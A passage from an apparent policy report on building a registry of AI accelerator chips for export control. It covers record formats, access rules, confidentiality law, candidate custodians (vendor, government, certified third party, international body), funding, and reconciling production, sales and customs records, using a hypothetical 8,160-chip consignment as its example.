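Location evidence is weaker. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence service. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and network delays to judge whether they are at authorized locations. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers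 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. They can't distinguish two warehouses in the same city. The custodian should therefore record "within 32 kilometres of L-07, by network delay" rather than "location confirmed", which would overstate the evidence.

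US export law directs officials to keep the cost of reporting requirements as low as effective enforcement allows. That favours the minimal record for old chips and domestic sales, and the full record for licensed exports, where the exporter already has most of the information.

### One entry from factory to repair

The custodian shouldn't overwrite an entry when something changes. Each change should be a new event added below the old ones, and the current state of the chip is whatever the latest events add up to. Package P-20417 might have this history:

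| Date | Event | New information | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Manufacture | Package, module M-5083, public-key hash, model | Nvidia |
| 24 March | Assembly | Parent is server S-0112 | Server manufacturer |
| 14 April | Sale | Owner, end user, approved site, authorization number | Nvidia and the cloud company |
| 9 May | Installation | In service; first signed answer from the chip | Cloud company and custodian |
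| 2 September | Failure | Out of S-0112, sent to a named workshop | Cloud company and workshop |
| 30 September | Repair | Package moved to module M-9310 | Workshop |
| 12 October | Return | Spare, in the storeroom at L-07 | Workshop and cloud company |

If each event had overwritten the last, the October entry would describe a spare in module M-9310, with no sign that the package had ever been in S-0112. An inspector who later found a module labelled M-5083 in another country would assume that it carried P-20417. The history shows that the workshop kept the old module, so the inspector should ask the workshop where it went.

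Every event should also include a hash of the one before it. If someone altered the record of the April sale, its hash would change and no longer match the one in the May event. The signatures also protect against the custodian, which can't forge the cloud company's agreement to a sale. But the hashes don't reveal whether someone has deleted the newest events, so the custodian should give each signer a signed receipt.

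Signatures take up little storage, so the registry doesn't need to limit their number to save space. This history has 11 signatures, and if all 8,160 packages had the same number, post-quantum signatures of the size Caliptra uses would take up about 415 megabytes.

### Status codes and who can set them

| Status | Meaning | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Enrolled at the factory and not yet sold | Manufacturer |
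| In transit | On its way to a new owner | Seller |
| In service | Installed in a named server | Owner |
| Spare | Stored without power | Owner |
| In repair | With a named workshop | Owner and workshop |
| Missing | The owner can't account for it, or an inspector couldn't find it | Owner or inspector |
| Destroyed | Physically destroyed | Manufacturer or approved recycler |

Both the seller and the buyer must sign for a sale, so that nobody can register a chip to another company without its consent. The seller remains responsible for the chip until the buyer signs, which gives the seller a reason to follow up with a buyer who doesn't confirm. An owner can report a chip missing without anyone else's signature, but only an inspector who has seen the chip can clear that status. Otherwise a company that had sold chips illegally could list them as missing and then claim to have found them shortly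 before an inspection.

The registry should show "status not confirmed" and "holder not confirmed" as warnings beside these codes, without replacing them, because most chips with these warnings are probably still in service.

### Who may ask what

Most users of the registry need only one fact from it, so the custodian can let people in each role ask a fixed set of questions but not browse the entries.

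| Role | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Has the buyer confirmed the chips I sold? | Yes or no, for its own sales |
| Owner | What do you hold about my chips? | The full entries, from the date it became owner |
| Prospective buyer | Is this chip listed as missing? | "Missing" or "not listed as missing" |
| Customs officer | Does this chip belong in this shipment? | Match or mismatch, and the authorized destination |
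| Licensing authority | What does this company hold, and where? | The full entries for chips under its controls |
| Foreign government | Which registered chips are at sites in our country? | Models, numbers and sites, if an agreement allows it |
| Public | How many chips are registered, and how many are missing? | Rounded totals, some months old |

The custodian's reply to a buyer should make clear that "not listed as missing" doesn't mean the seller owns the chip, because a thief may sell a module before its owner notices the loss. The custodian should also avoid telling anyone who enters a number whether it exists, because a forger could try numbers until they found real ones to copy. It could instead ask the buyer for a signed answer from the chip, which proves that the buyer or seller has the chip. For a boxed module with only a label, the custodian could allow a few lookups a day.

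Vendors shouldn't see resales. Nvidia would learn which customers were shrinking their fleets and who its resellers' customers were. Public totals can leak similar information. If the cloud company were the only registered owner in its country, a national total of 8,160 would reveal exactly how many chips it had bought, so the custodian should publish a country's total only when it covers several owners of similar size. The US chip industry raised similar concerns about NIST's draft traceability framework. Companies that fear exposure also have a reason to report as little as they can.

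### Confidentiality under US law

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers information that the government obtains through export licences, reporting requirements, investigations or international agreements. Commerce must withhold this information from the public, even under freedom-of-information requests, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest. Huizenga's text would apply the same rule to its record of chips.

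This protects companies' trade secrets well, but it makes the buyer's question harder to answer. If Commerce ran the registry, it would probably need a national-interest determination before telling a foreign broker that a chip was missing. A single determination might cover all such yes-or-no answers, though the subsection doesn't settle this.

Congress and other agencies can also get confidential data from Commerce. A congressional committee with jurisdiction can get the data if its chair or its most senior minority member asks, but it can't disclose what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Agencies that enforce export controls must share relevant information with one another, and Commerce can share it with other agencies case by case.

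Customs officers also have the shipment details that exporters file electronically. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* limits the use of these filings to official purposes, including export control. An officer could compare a filing with the registry's response without giving the custodian a copy of the filing.

The subsection does not provide for sharing entries with foreign governments, which a treaty would require. Chemical weapons law offers a model. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* provision exempts business secrets that companies report under the Chemical Weapons Convention from freedom-of-information requests, but it makes an exception for disclosure to the Technical Secretariat, the staff of the treaty's inspection body. Separate rules in the Code of Federal Regulations govern what the US government discloses to that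 body. Congress could write a similar exception for a chip treaty, limited to the fields that inspectors need.

### Data that can't leave the country

Some countries require certain data to stay on servers within their borders, or restrict what companies may send abroad. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. That could affect reports on the H200s that the US now lets Nvidia sell there. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce must propose how its rules would work in countries with such laws, and be flexible where those laws require a new approach.

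One approach is to split the entry between a local body, which would hold the company's name, street address and staff contacts, and the custodian abroad, which would hold the public-key hash, model, status and country. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip's own location check may reveal only its general location, which suits this division. The custodian would still have to send someone to the local body or the site to resolve a suspicious case. If the government hosting the local body were the suspected smuggler, a split record would give little protection.

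### Query logs, breaches and mistakes

The custodian should log who asked about which chip, when, and what answer they got. These logs expose an official who looks up the fleet of a friend's competitor, or someone posing as a buyer who tries thousands of serial numbers. They are also sensitive, because a buyer's lookups reveal what it plans to buy. The custodian could delete records of buyers' queries after a few months unless they concerned a missing chip.

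Owners have a fair claim to know who has looked at their entries, but they shouldn't find out immediately. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must come at random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. An owner who saw a burst of official queries about one site would be warned of an inspection. The custodian could show owners these queries six months later, or after the inspection.

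A stolen copy of the registry would show thieves where to find valuable chips. At $30,000 each, the 160 boxed spares in the hypothetical storeroom would be worth $4.8 million, and they are much easier to carry than servers. Governments have lost sensitive databases before, as in 2015, when the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 21.5 million people. If company names and addresses were kept in a separate database, under different keys and administrators, a thief who took the chip entries would get only codes such as C-31 and L-07. The public keys would not help a thief impersonate any chip, as long as the signature algorithm is sound.

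Honest mistakes will be far more common than attacks. If one entry in 1,000 had an error, the consignment would have about eight errors. If a clerk reporting module M-5038 missing typed M-5083 instead, a buyer would refuse a good module, and the missing one would look clean. The custodian should add a correction that points to the mistaken event and leave both in the history. For chips with a device key, the owner can settle most disputes within minutes by having the chip sign a random number.

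Harder disputes need an appeal process. Huizenga's text would also carry over section 1762 of the 2018 Act, which exempts most export-control decisions from the usual administrative procedures and from ordinary court review. If an official wrongly listed chips as missing, their owner might have no easy way to challenge the listing in court. The registry's own rules should therefore set a deadline for deciding appeals and assign each one to a reviewer who did not make the original entry. Owners who promptly correct their own errors should not be penalised. Export law already treats an effective compliance programme as a reason to reduce civil penalties, and quick corrections could count towards such a programme.

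### Comparing lists without opening them

Sometimes two parties want to know which chips appear on both their lists, but neither wants to hand its list over. Exchanging hashes of the serial numbers would not keep the lists secret. Although a hash function can't be reversed, anyone can hash every possible serial number and compare the results. The invented numbers here, M followed by four digits, allow only 10,000 possibilities. A 13-digit number allows 10 trillion, but a good gaming card can compute about 20 billion hashes a second and would finish in just over eight minutes.

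A salt is a random string hashed along with the serial number. If the salt is public, an attacker has to repeat the search for each entry, which would take one card about 47 days for the whole consignment. A long, secret salt makes the search infeasible, so the hash becomes a commitment, which fixes the entry without revealing it.

Each night, the custodian could make a salted hash of every entry and publish a single hash that covers them all, using the pairing method proposed for TSMC's die IDs. To prove later what an entry contained on a given night, it would reveal the entry, its salt and 13 other hashes, which is enough for 8,160 entries because 2¹³ = 8,192. An owner accused of backdating a transfer could use this proof as evidence. The method would also expose a custodian that had deleted recent events.

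Secret salts prevent comparison, though, because the same chip has a different hash on each list. Two parties could share a salt, but each could then guess the other's entries. Private set intersection solves this. Suppose a foreign customs service has seized three modules and wants to compare them with the custodian's list of two missing ones. An agreed public method turns each identifier into a number. The seized modules become 2, 3 and 4, and the missing ones become 3 and 13. The customs service picks a secret number, 3, and the custodian picks 5. All results are remainders after division by 23.

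1. The customs service raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends the results, 8, 4 and 18.
2. The custodian raises these to the power of 5 and returns 16, 12 and 3, in the same order.
3. The custodian raises its own numbers to the power of 5 and sends 13 and 4.
4. The customs service raises these to the power of 3 and gets 12 and 18.

The number 12 appears in both results, so the second seized module is on the missing list. The method works because raising a number to the powers 3 and 5 gives the same result in either order. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither side could work out the other's numbers. The customs service learns only which modules match and how many are on the missing list, while the custodian learns that the service is checking three modules.

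With this method, the customs service could extract the whole missing list by submitting every plausible serial number, and the custodian couldn't tell that it was guessing. Limiting the number of items helps, and so does using public-key hashes instead of serial numbers, because nobody can guess a hash without having seen the chip's certificate. A large quantum computer could also break this version, so someone who recorded the exchange might be able to read it years later.

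Hiding ordinary buyers' queries from the custodian could be a mistake. When a broker asks openly about a missing B200, the custodian learns that the chip has surfaced and who was offered it. Private set intersection would hide this information, so the custodian should reserve that method for governments and large companies that would otherwise refuse to compare lists.

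## Choosing who holds the registry

The custodian receives owners' reports, answers queries and follows up when a chip stops responding. It could be the chip's vendor, a government agency, an independent organization that the government certifies, or an international body.

| | Vendor | Government | Independent custodian | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data it already has | Serial numbers, keys, first buyers | Licence applications, export filings | None | None |
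| Main incentive | Sell more chips | Enforce its own export rules | Keep its certification and income | Keep its members |
| Legal power | Sales contracts | Penalties and compulsory reports | Whatever its certification gives it | Whatever a treaty gives it |
| Security | Large security staff | Large target, uneven record | Small staff | Spies already target such bodies |
| Foreign acceptance | Fair, since buyers already deal with it | Poor outside close allies | Depends on who certifies it | Best |
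| If the holder fails | The list may be sold or abandoned | Updates stop when funding lapses | Records are lost without a backup | Members withdraw |

No holder has a clear advantage on security. Hackers stole employee passwords and internal files from Nvidia in 2022, and in 2023 a group based in China read the Commerce Secretary's email. In 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian agents trying to break into the wireless network of the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. A small independent custodian would face similar attackers with fewer security staff.

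### The vendor

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, is the nearest thing to a vendor-held registry in use today. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud, where a dashboard lists the customer's GPUs and groups them by location. Nvidia says the agent can't change a server's settings, and has published the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects.

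Once a day, or on request, the agent also runs an attestation check on each GPU through Nvidia's verification service. The check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. For the older H100 and H200, the service provides an inventory without attestation, even though both chips have the hardware for attestation. A B200's registry entry would therefore depend on the chip's device key, while an H100's would depend on what the software on the owner's server reports.

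Nvidia did not design the service for governments. In August 2025, when some policymakers wanted remote off switches in exported chips, Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). That December, it described the monitoring software as optional and repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware.

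The service became less optional during 2026. By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia announced a broader requirement on 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress. It covers GPU rental companies everywhere outside the United States, and its stated purpose is to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg saw the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

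The best argument for a vendor-held registry is that it could be set up quickly. Nvidia already knows the serial number, key and first buyer of every chip it sells, and its software is running on more than 100,000 GPUs. It can also refuse to supply a customer who won't take part, without waiting for a new law.

Coverage is still small. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips than the service now monitors. The new requirement also leaves out universities, ordinary companies and resellers, some of which appear in reports of diversion.

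The service also lacks much of what a registry needs. Suppose the cloud company in the earlier made-up example enrolled its servers and then secretly sold 360 accelerators, 200 from the servers and all 160 spares. The dashboard would show 200 fewer GPUs, which someone at Nvidia might notice. The spares would never have appeared on it, because a boxed module doesn't run the agent. Nvidia's description also doesn't mention recording an approved site for each chip or asking a new owner to confirm a purchase.

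Nvidia's incentives are the bigger problem. It earns the same from a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it, and each diversion it finds embarrasses the company or loses it a customer. Penalties and hostile hearings give it reasons to look for diversions, but a company under that pressure may prefer a narrow search to a wide one.

The debate over the Chip Security Act gives some reason to be cautious about the industry's claims of what is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to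 requests for comment.

A vendor that held the registry would also see its customers' resales, and it shouldn't have that information. Each vendor would have its own list, because AMD, for example, is unlikely to report its customers to Nvidia. Some vendors also won't last. Graphcore, a British company that once hoped to compete with Nvidia, ran short of money and sold itself to SoftBank in 2024. The buyer of such a company might see little reason to keep an old customer list up to date.

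### The government

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, made a detailed case for a government registry before the 2024 US election. It proposed that BIS require chipmakers to register each high-end AI chip they make and owners to report each transfer. Registration would be simple to enforce because Nvidia and AMD then held more than 95 per cent of the market, so BIS would deal with two or three companies.

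Transfers were harder to regulate because Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. It suggested extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology, and cutting off companies that didn't comply. It expected allies to object to this as American overreach. It also expected the White House to act before Congress, which was deadlocked, but two years later Congress looks more likely to act first.

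The legal basis for a registry is the clause in Huizenga's 2026 text under which the Secretary of Commerce "may" "maintain a record" of each covered product's location and end user. The record is optional, so Commerce could meet all the Act's duties with site inspections or location signals instead.

The table compares this text with the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the bill that Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025.

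| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of chips | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Who can be made to supply data for it | Holders of export licences or other authorizations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the product |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A security mechanism, which may be audits, company attestations or location signals |
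| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days | One year |
| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The later text would give Commerce much wider power to collect data than the Senate bill would have. Under the Senate bill, a foreign reseller with no US licence could have ignored a request for information. The later text would cover that reseller, and perhaps even the company that guards the building. Most of the other changes favour the industry. Rehman suspects that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines, but points out that they are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

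The 2026 text leaves out chips inside the United States and may also miss some that are already abroad. The duty to supply data covers only products "being exported", re-exported or transferred abroad. If an H100 left the country in 2024 and never changes hands again, nobody may have to report it, although the Huizenga text does let Commerce verify the ownership and location of chips already overseas. It is also unclear whether factories must supply data. The data clause covers people involved in manufacture, but another provision excuses companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, from the security requirements.

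On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Faisal reports was the last approval needed. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by the next day, but it should soon be clear whether the record clause survived. If it did not, BIS could still collect much of the same information by attaching reporting conditions to export licences, as Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023.

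Legal power is the strongest argument for a government custodian. Only a government can fine an owner who lies or prosecute a smuggler, and BIS already knows what each licence allows. BIS also has the clearest need for the registry because, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, it can't reliably follow chips after the first export.

Foreign buyers have the strongest objection. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that a badly calibrated Act could erode the trust that American chip sales depend on. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that location data could reveal sensitive sites, and that law-abiding companies would bear the costs while smugglers evaded the system.

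Supporters of the bill have responded that companies would run the checks themselves. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, contrasted the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip whose keys the US government would have held. It argued that under the bill, companies would notify the government only after confirming that chips had been diverted.

This reply doesn't fit the bill's text very well. The Senate bill would have required licence holders to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, a lower bar than confirmation. It also contained the record clause from the start, so Commerce could ask for the location of every exported chip, diverted or not. Commerce might never use that power, but a foreign buyer would be sensible to assume that it will. Foster has added to the uncertainty by saying he will propose licences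 to operate advanced GPUs, which someone would check before a chip could connect. The registry, which began as an aid to inspectors, could then become a list of permits.

Allied governments may see shared tracking differently from the companies in their countries. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own export controls, cannot see where goods end up and would gain from shared tracking. That seems right for their licensing officials. A cloud company in Malaysia would gain much less, unless registration gave it easier access to chips. Both versions of the Chip Security Act ask the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which would help such companies.

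BIS also has little capacity to spare. Convergence Analysis called it "severely underfunded", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described its resources as "extremely constrained". If a registry covered a million exported chips and one in 1,000 stopped responding without explanation each week, BIS would have 1,000 cases a week, as many as the overseas checks it carried out in all of 2021. Staff would have to follow up on each case, though emails would settle most of them.

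A government registry can also stop working when its funding lapses. Much of the US government closed for 43 days in late 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. During a similar shutdown, owners would keep reporting chip sales, but nobody would check the reports or answer customs officers' questions.

### A certified third party

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the best-developed argument for bringing in an outsider. It recommends "ping-based" location checks, which time a chip's replies to servers at known locations, with inspectors following up on suspicious results.

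CSET wants a single entity to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and for reporting when it is somewhere else, however often the chip changes hands. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Alternatively, each owner or exporter could be responsible for its own chips. But if the cloud company resold 40 of the consignment's servers, and the buyer sold them on a month later, three companies would have been responsible for the 320 accelerators in turn, and any of them could claim that another should have reported the move.

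CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It doesn't go as far as recommending an independent registry, so BIS or Nvidia could still hold the list of intended locations. But the same conflict of interest could arise there, because whoever controls the list can make a diverted chip look compliant by changing the chip's intended location.

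CSET also proposes a gradual start, in which each responsible entity would first choose its own verification method and BIS could require the best of them after a testing period. This would produce several lists in the early years. Commerce should therefore set a common format at the start, because merging the lists could otherwise take longer than the testing.

No certified third party exists yet to hold the registry. Avellar and Grunewald note that there is no system for accrediting outside auditors of chip exports, although one could help BIS check more exports. A new custodian would start with no data or reputation, and its powers would have to come from its certification and from licence conditions that require owners to report to it. Foreign buyers might trust it more than BIS, but only if the certification limited what BIS could obtain from it without a formal demand.

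A custodian that is independent of the vendor can still be unreliable. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, was independent of the websites it certified, but in 2011 hackers used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on Iranians. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, the Dutch government took over its operations, and it was bankrupt within weeks of the news. Dutch government websites that relied on DigiNotar had to replace their certificates quickly.

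Companies that run newer internet domains such as .shop must regularly deposit a copy of their records with an independent agent. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, also keeps standby operators under contract, and one of them took over .wed when its operator failed in 2017. A certified chip custodian should likewise have to deposit copies of its registry, and a second organization should be ready to run the registry from the deposited copy.

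### An international body

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements assume that an international body would hold the registry. Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on a consortium of governments, while another has a looser global body collecting production and sales figures. The most detailed design is for a non-profit called OHGOOD, short for "Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database".

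Manufacturers would send OHGOOD an entry for each chip when they made it. Buyers would have to confirm each purchase, and both sides would report it within about seven days. Companies would prove who they are, and who ultimately controls them, when they opened an account. Chips sold in small numbers to low-risk buyers, such as gamers, would no longer be actively tracked, but a record of the sale would be kept in case a chip later turned up in a large cluster. Older models could drop out as they became obsolete.

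OHGOOD would go further than export control needs. It would record who rents chips as well as who owns them, since many AI developers own few chips themselves, and it would publish the whole register by default, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's public database of reactors. But a reactor can't be stolen and its neighbors already know where it is, whereas publishing the address of 160 boxed B200s would invite theft. The role-based access described for the consignment would serve a treaty almost as well as a public register.

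The main reason to want an international holder is that foreign governments are more likely to accept one. China will not report its data centres to the US Commerce Department, and Washington would not accept a Chinese list. A body that both countries had joined could hold records that neither would give the other directly.

That body needs a treaty first, and none is close. Without one, it could ask Nvidia and AMD for their data but couldn't make anyone report a resale. OHGOOD's design tries to depend less on a treaty by having vendors refuse to supply companies that break the rules and look harder at sales to countries that enforce them badly. For now this would work only as far as American companies and the US government wanted it to, which Chinese buyers would notice.

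An international body does not need to hold every entry itself. Under the nuclear safeguards system, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and reports them to the agency, which checks them by inspection. Similarly, a national chip registry built for export control could later report to an international inspectorate, as long as it recorded domestic chips too. The 2026 text's treatment of chips inside the United States would therefore be a bigger problem for a treaty than for export control.

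### Who pays

If exporters sold a million covered chips a year, Fist and Grunewald's 2023 cost estimate of $11 million a year would work out to $11 a chip. Chip numbers have grown a lot since then, so suppose the true cost is ten times higher. The fee would then be $110 a chip, less than half a per cent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. For the whole consignment, it would total about $900,000 on a purchase of roughly $245 million.

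How the money reaches the custodian matters more than the amount. Nvidia currently offers Fleet Intelligence free, but a company can stop funding a free service at any time. If BIS ran the registry, Congress would have to fund it each year. Convergence Analysis points out that a president can order BIS to create a registry but usually can't fund it without Congress.

An independent custodian could be funded by fees, but that creates another conflict of interest. If vendors or owners could choose among several custodians, each custodian would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, when the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings. BIS should choose the custodian and set a fee that is the same for every chip, which the seller pays once, at the first sale.

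OHGOOD's design includes a deposit instead. The chip designer would pay perhaps 5 per cent of the price when it made the chip, and the custodian would return the money in five yearly instalments to whoever then owned it. On the made-up consignment the deposit would be $1,500 a chip, or $12.24 million in all, and the custodian would return $2.45 million each year. At 4 per cent interest it would earn about $1.5 million over the five years, which is more than the fee above. Owners would have a reason to register their purchases, because only registered owners would get refunds. The custodian could also start its inquiries with the chips whose instalments went unclaimed.

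The deposit is a weak defence against deliberate diversion. If the cloud company sold the 360 accelerators and lost only the deposits on those chips, it would forfeit at most $540,000 for chips worth $10.8 million. Losing the deposit on the entire consignment would cost it more than the 360 chips are worth in the first year, but not after the first instalment had been repaid. Deterrence would still depend mainly on criminal penalties.

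### Dividing the records

Each of the four holders is good at part of the job, so dividing the records among them makes sense. For export control, the division could look like this.

| Records | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity, certificate, model, first buyer | Vendor | It makes the chip and can vouch for its key |
| Owner, site, server, status, checks, history | Certified custodian | It gains nothing from sales or from licence decisions |
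| Licences, their conditions, investigations | BIS | It already has them and can compel answers |
| Encrypted copy of the custodian's records | Escrow agent | It keeps the registry alive if the custodian fails |

The hash of each chip's public key would link the lists. When the cloud company resold 40 servers, it and the buyer would sign the transfer. The custodian would then ask BIS whether licence A-118 allows that buyer to have them, and BIS would answer yes or no. If the answer was yes, the custodian would change 320 entries, and Nvidia would learn nothing about the sale.

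This arrangement also makes cheating harder for insiders. A dishonest employee of the custodian couldn't add imaginary chips to replace missing ones, because Nvidia would have no certificates for them. Somebody at Nvidia could certify a false chip but couldn't change the recorded owner of a real one. To cheat, the two would have to work together, or one of them would have to work with the owner.

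The drawback is that three organizations can each assume that another is looking for a missing chip, so CSET's argument for one responsible entity is especially strong here. The records can stay in several places, but the rules should make the custodian responsible for asking about any chip with no recent reports, and set a deadline for it to refer the case to BIS.

Most of these pieces won't exist for the next year or two, so a first registry will probably combine Nvidia's existing inventory service with BIS's licences. Commerce could make this registry easier to replace later by requiring Nvidia and other vendors to export their inventories in the common format, and by setting an end date for the interim arrangement. Otherwise the vendor's list may become the permanent registry, because everyone will have connected their systems to it.

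BIS should test the custodian's escrow copy of the registry before needing it. Once a year, the standby operator could load the latest copy and use it to answer a few hundred real queries, such as the owner and site of 200 of the consignment's packages. If the answers differed from the custodian's, BIS would learn that the backup was broken while the custodian could still fix it.

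## Reconciling the registry with production, sales and export records

Every registry entry comes from a report, so a custodian who only compares new reports with old ones will miss whatever nobody reported. Reconciliation means comparing the registry with records that other organizations keep for their own purposes, and explaining every difference. Factories, server makers, customs offices and repair departments count accelerators or products that contain them, and most have no reason to help an owner hide a sale.

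Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that US export controls assume officials can verify the end user and detect diversion after a sale, but don't themselves give officials a way to do either.

### What each record counts

| Record | What it counts | Who holds it | What requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts and good dies | Wafers and dies | Chip factory | For some designers' chips, the 2025 foundry rule |
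| Packaging output | Packages that passed or failed | Packaging company | Nothing, beyond transistor counts for some chips |
| Vendor shipments | Modules, by serial number | Vendor | US export rules, which make exporters keep records for five years |
| Server makers' sales | Servers | Server maker | The same rules, where the sale is subject to them |
| US export filings | Goods leaving the United States, by customs code and value | Census Bureau and customs | US foreign trade regulations |
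| Import declarations | Goods arriving, by customs code and value | The importing country's customs service | That country's customs law |
| Licence applications and reports | Units and processing performance | BIS | US export rules |
| Warranty claims | Failed modules, by serial number | Vendor or server maker | The sales contract |

The January 2025 foundry rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security comes closest to a legal count of production, but it leaves out the largest designers. It requires chip factories to report each quarter on the controlled chips they make for "authorized" designers, which are companies in Taiwan and certain friendly countries that agree to supply information about themselves. Each report lists the designer, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold. Factories don't have to report on chips they make for "approved" designers, whom the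 government has already vetted. The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet. The reports would therefore cover a start-up's accelerator but not Nvidia's B200.

BIS reserved the right to require reports from approved designers that raise national security concerns. A registry would routinely need the same figures for every designer. The reporting periods end in January, April, July and October, close to the ends of Nvidia's accounting quarters, so the reports would be fairly easy to compare with Nvidia's accounts.

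US export filings don't cover most accelerators. Exporters file electronically when controlled goods leave the United States under a licence, but most accelerators never enter the country. If a server maker shipped accelerators straight from Taiwan to a cloud company in another country, the sale would still need any US authorization the rules require, but there would be no US export filing for it.

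Licence paperwork fills part of that gap. An American company that wants to sell H200s in China must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security how many it has already shipped to customers in the United States, because its exports to China may not exceed half the US total, measured in processing performance. Few other rules require a domestic sales figure. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the government allowed these sales, which implies declared US shipments of at least 80,000.

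The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will also produce records, because every sale of controlled chips to the five countries it added now needs either a licence or a report. According to Morrison Foerster, the reporting duty also covers companies that re-export the chips or transfer them within a country. BIS should therefore receive a document for every lawful shipment to those countries from now on, but it has none for many earlier shipments, which needed no licence.

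### Why honest records disagree

Everyone who handled the consignment could report it correctly and still give a different number. The chip factory would count 16,320 dies, the packaging company 8,160 packages and the server maker 1,000 servers. The importing country's customs service might record 1,000 machines on one line and a few hundred kilograms of computer parts on another, because the international customs code for parts uses weight as its standard unit. The code for servers also covers ordinary office servers.

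An analyst who knows only the total value of imports can estimate the number of chips by dividing by a price per chip, but the result depends heavily on the price assumed. Megaspeed's reported imports of about $4.6 billion would be 153,000 chips at $30,000 each, or 102,000 at $45,000. The reported count is 136,000.

Searching customs records for product names avoids this problem but finds few chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth only about $13.4 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total because it counted only chips that the documents named.

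Billing addresses can also cause mismatches. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there, because many buyers handle their invoices in Singapore. Comparing Nvidia's revenue by country with Singapore's imports would therefore show a gap of more than $20 billion even without any smuggling.

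Intermediaries also make the records harder to reconcile. The first buyer in Nvidia's records is often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which may sell through others, as Fortune (2025) described in a report on a fraud investigation in Singapore. Fortune reported that investigators traced servers from Singapore to Malaysia, but the home affairs minister said he did not know whether they had stayed there.

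Goods in transit may be recorded as exports in one quarter and as imports in the next. Repairs can also inflate import counts. If the cloud company sent 64 faulty modules back to the manufacturer and received 64 replacements, its country's import data would show 8,224 accelerators, although the company never held more than 8,160.

### Balancing the consignment

A registry can compare all these records if it first converts them to packages and picks a single cut-off time, such as midnight on 30 November. Each package the company received should then be somewhere:

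missing = shipped + replacements received − installed − spares − returned − resold − destroyed

Suppose Nvidia's records show 8,160 identities shipped. Software on the cloud company's servers lists 7,952 installed packages, and a scan of the storeroom finds 96 spares. Nvidia's repair department has received 64 faulty modules and has not yet sent replacements. Nobody has reported a resale or a destroyed chip.

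missing = 8,160 + 0 − 7,952 − 96 − 64 − 0 − 0 = 48

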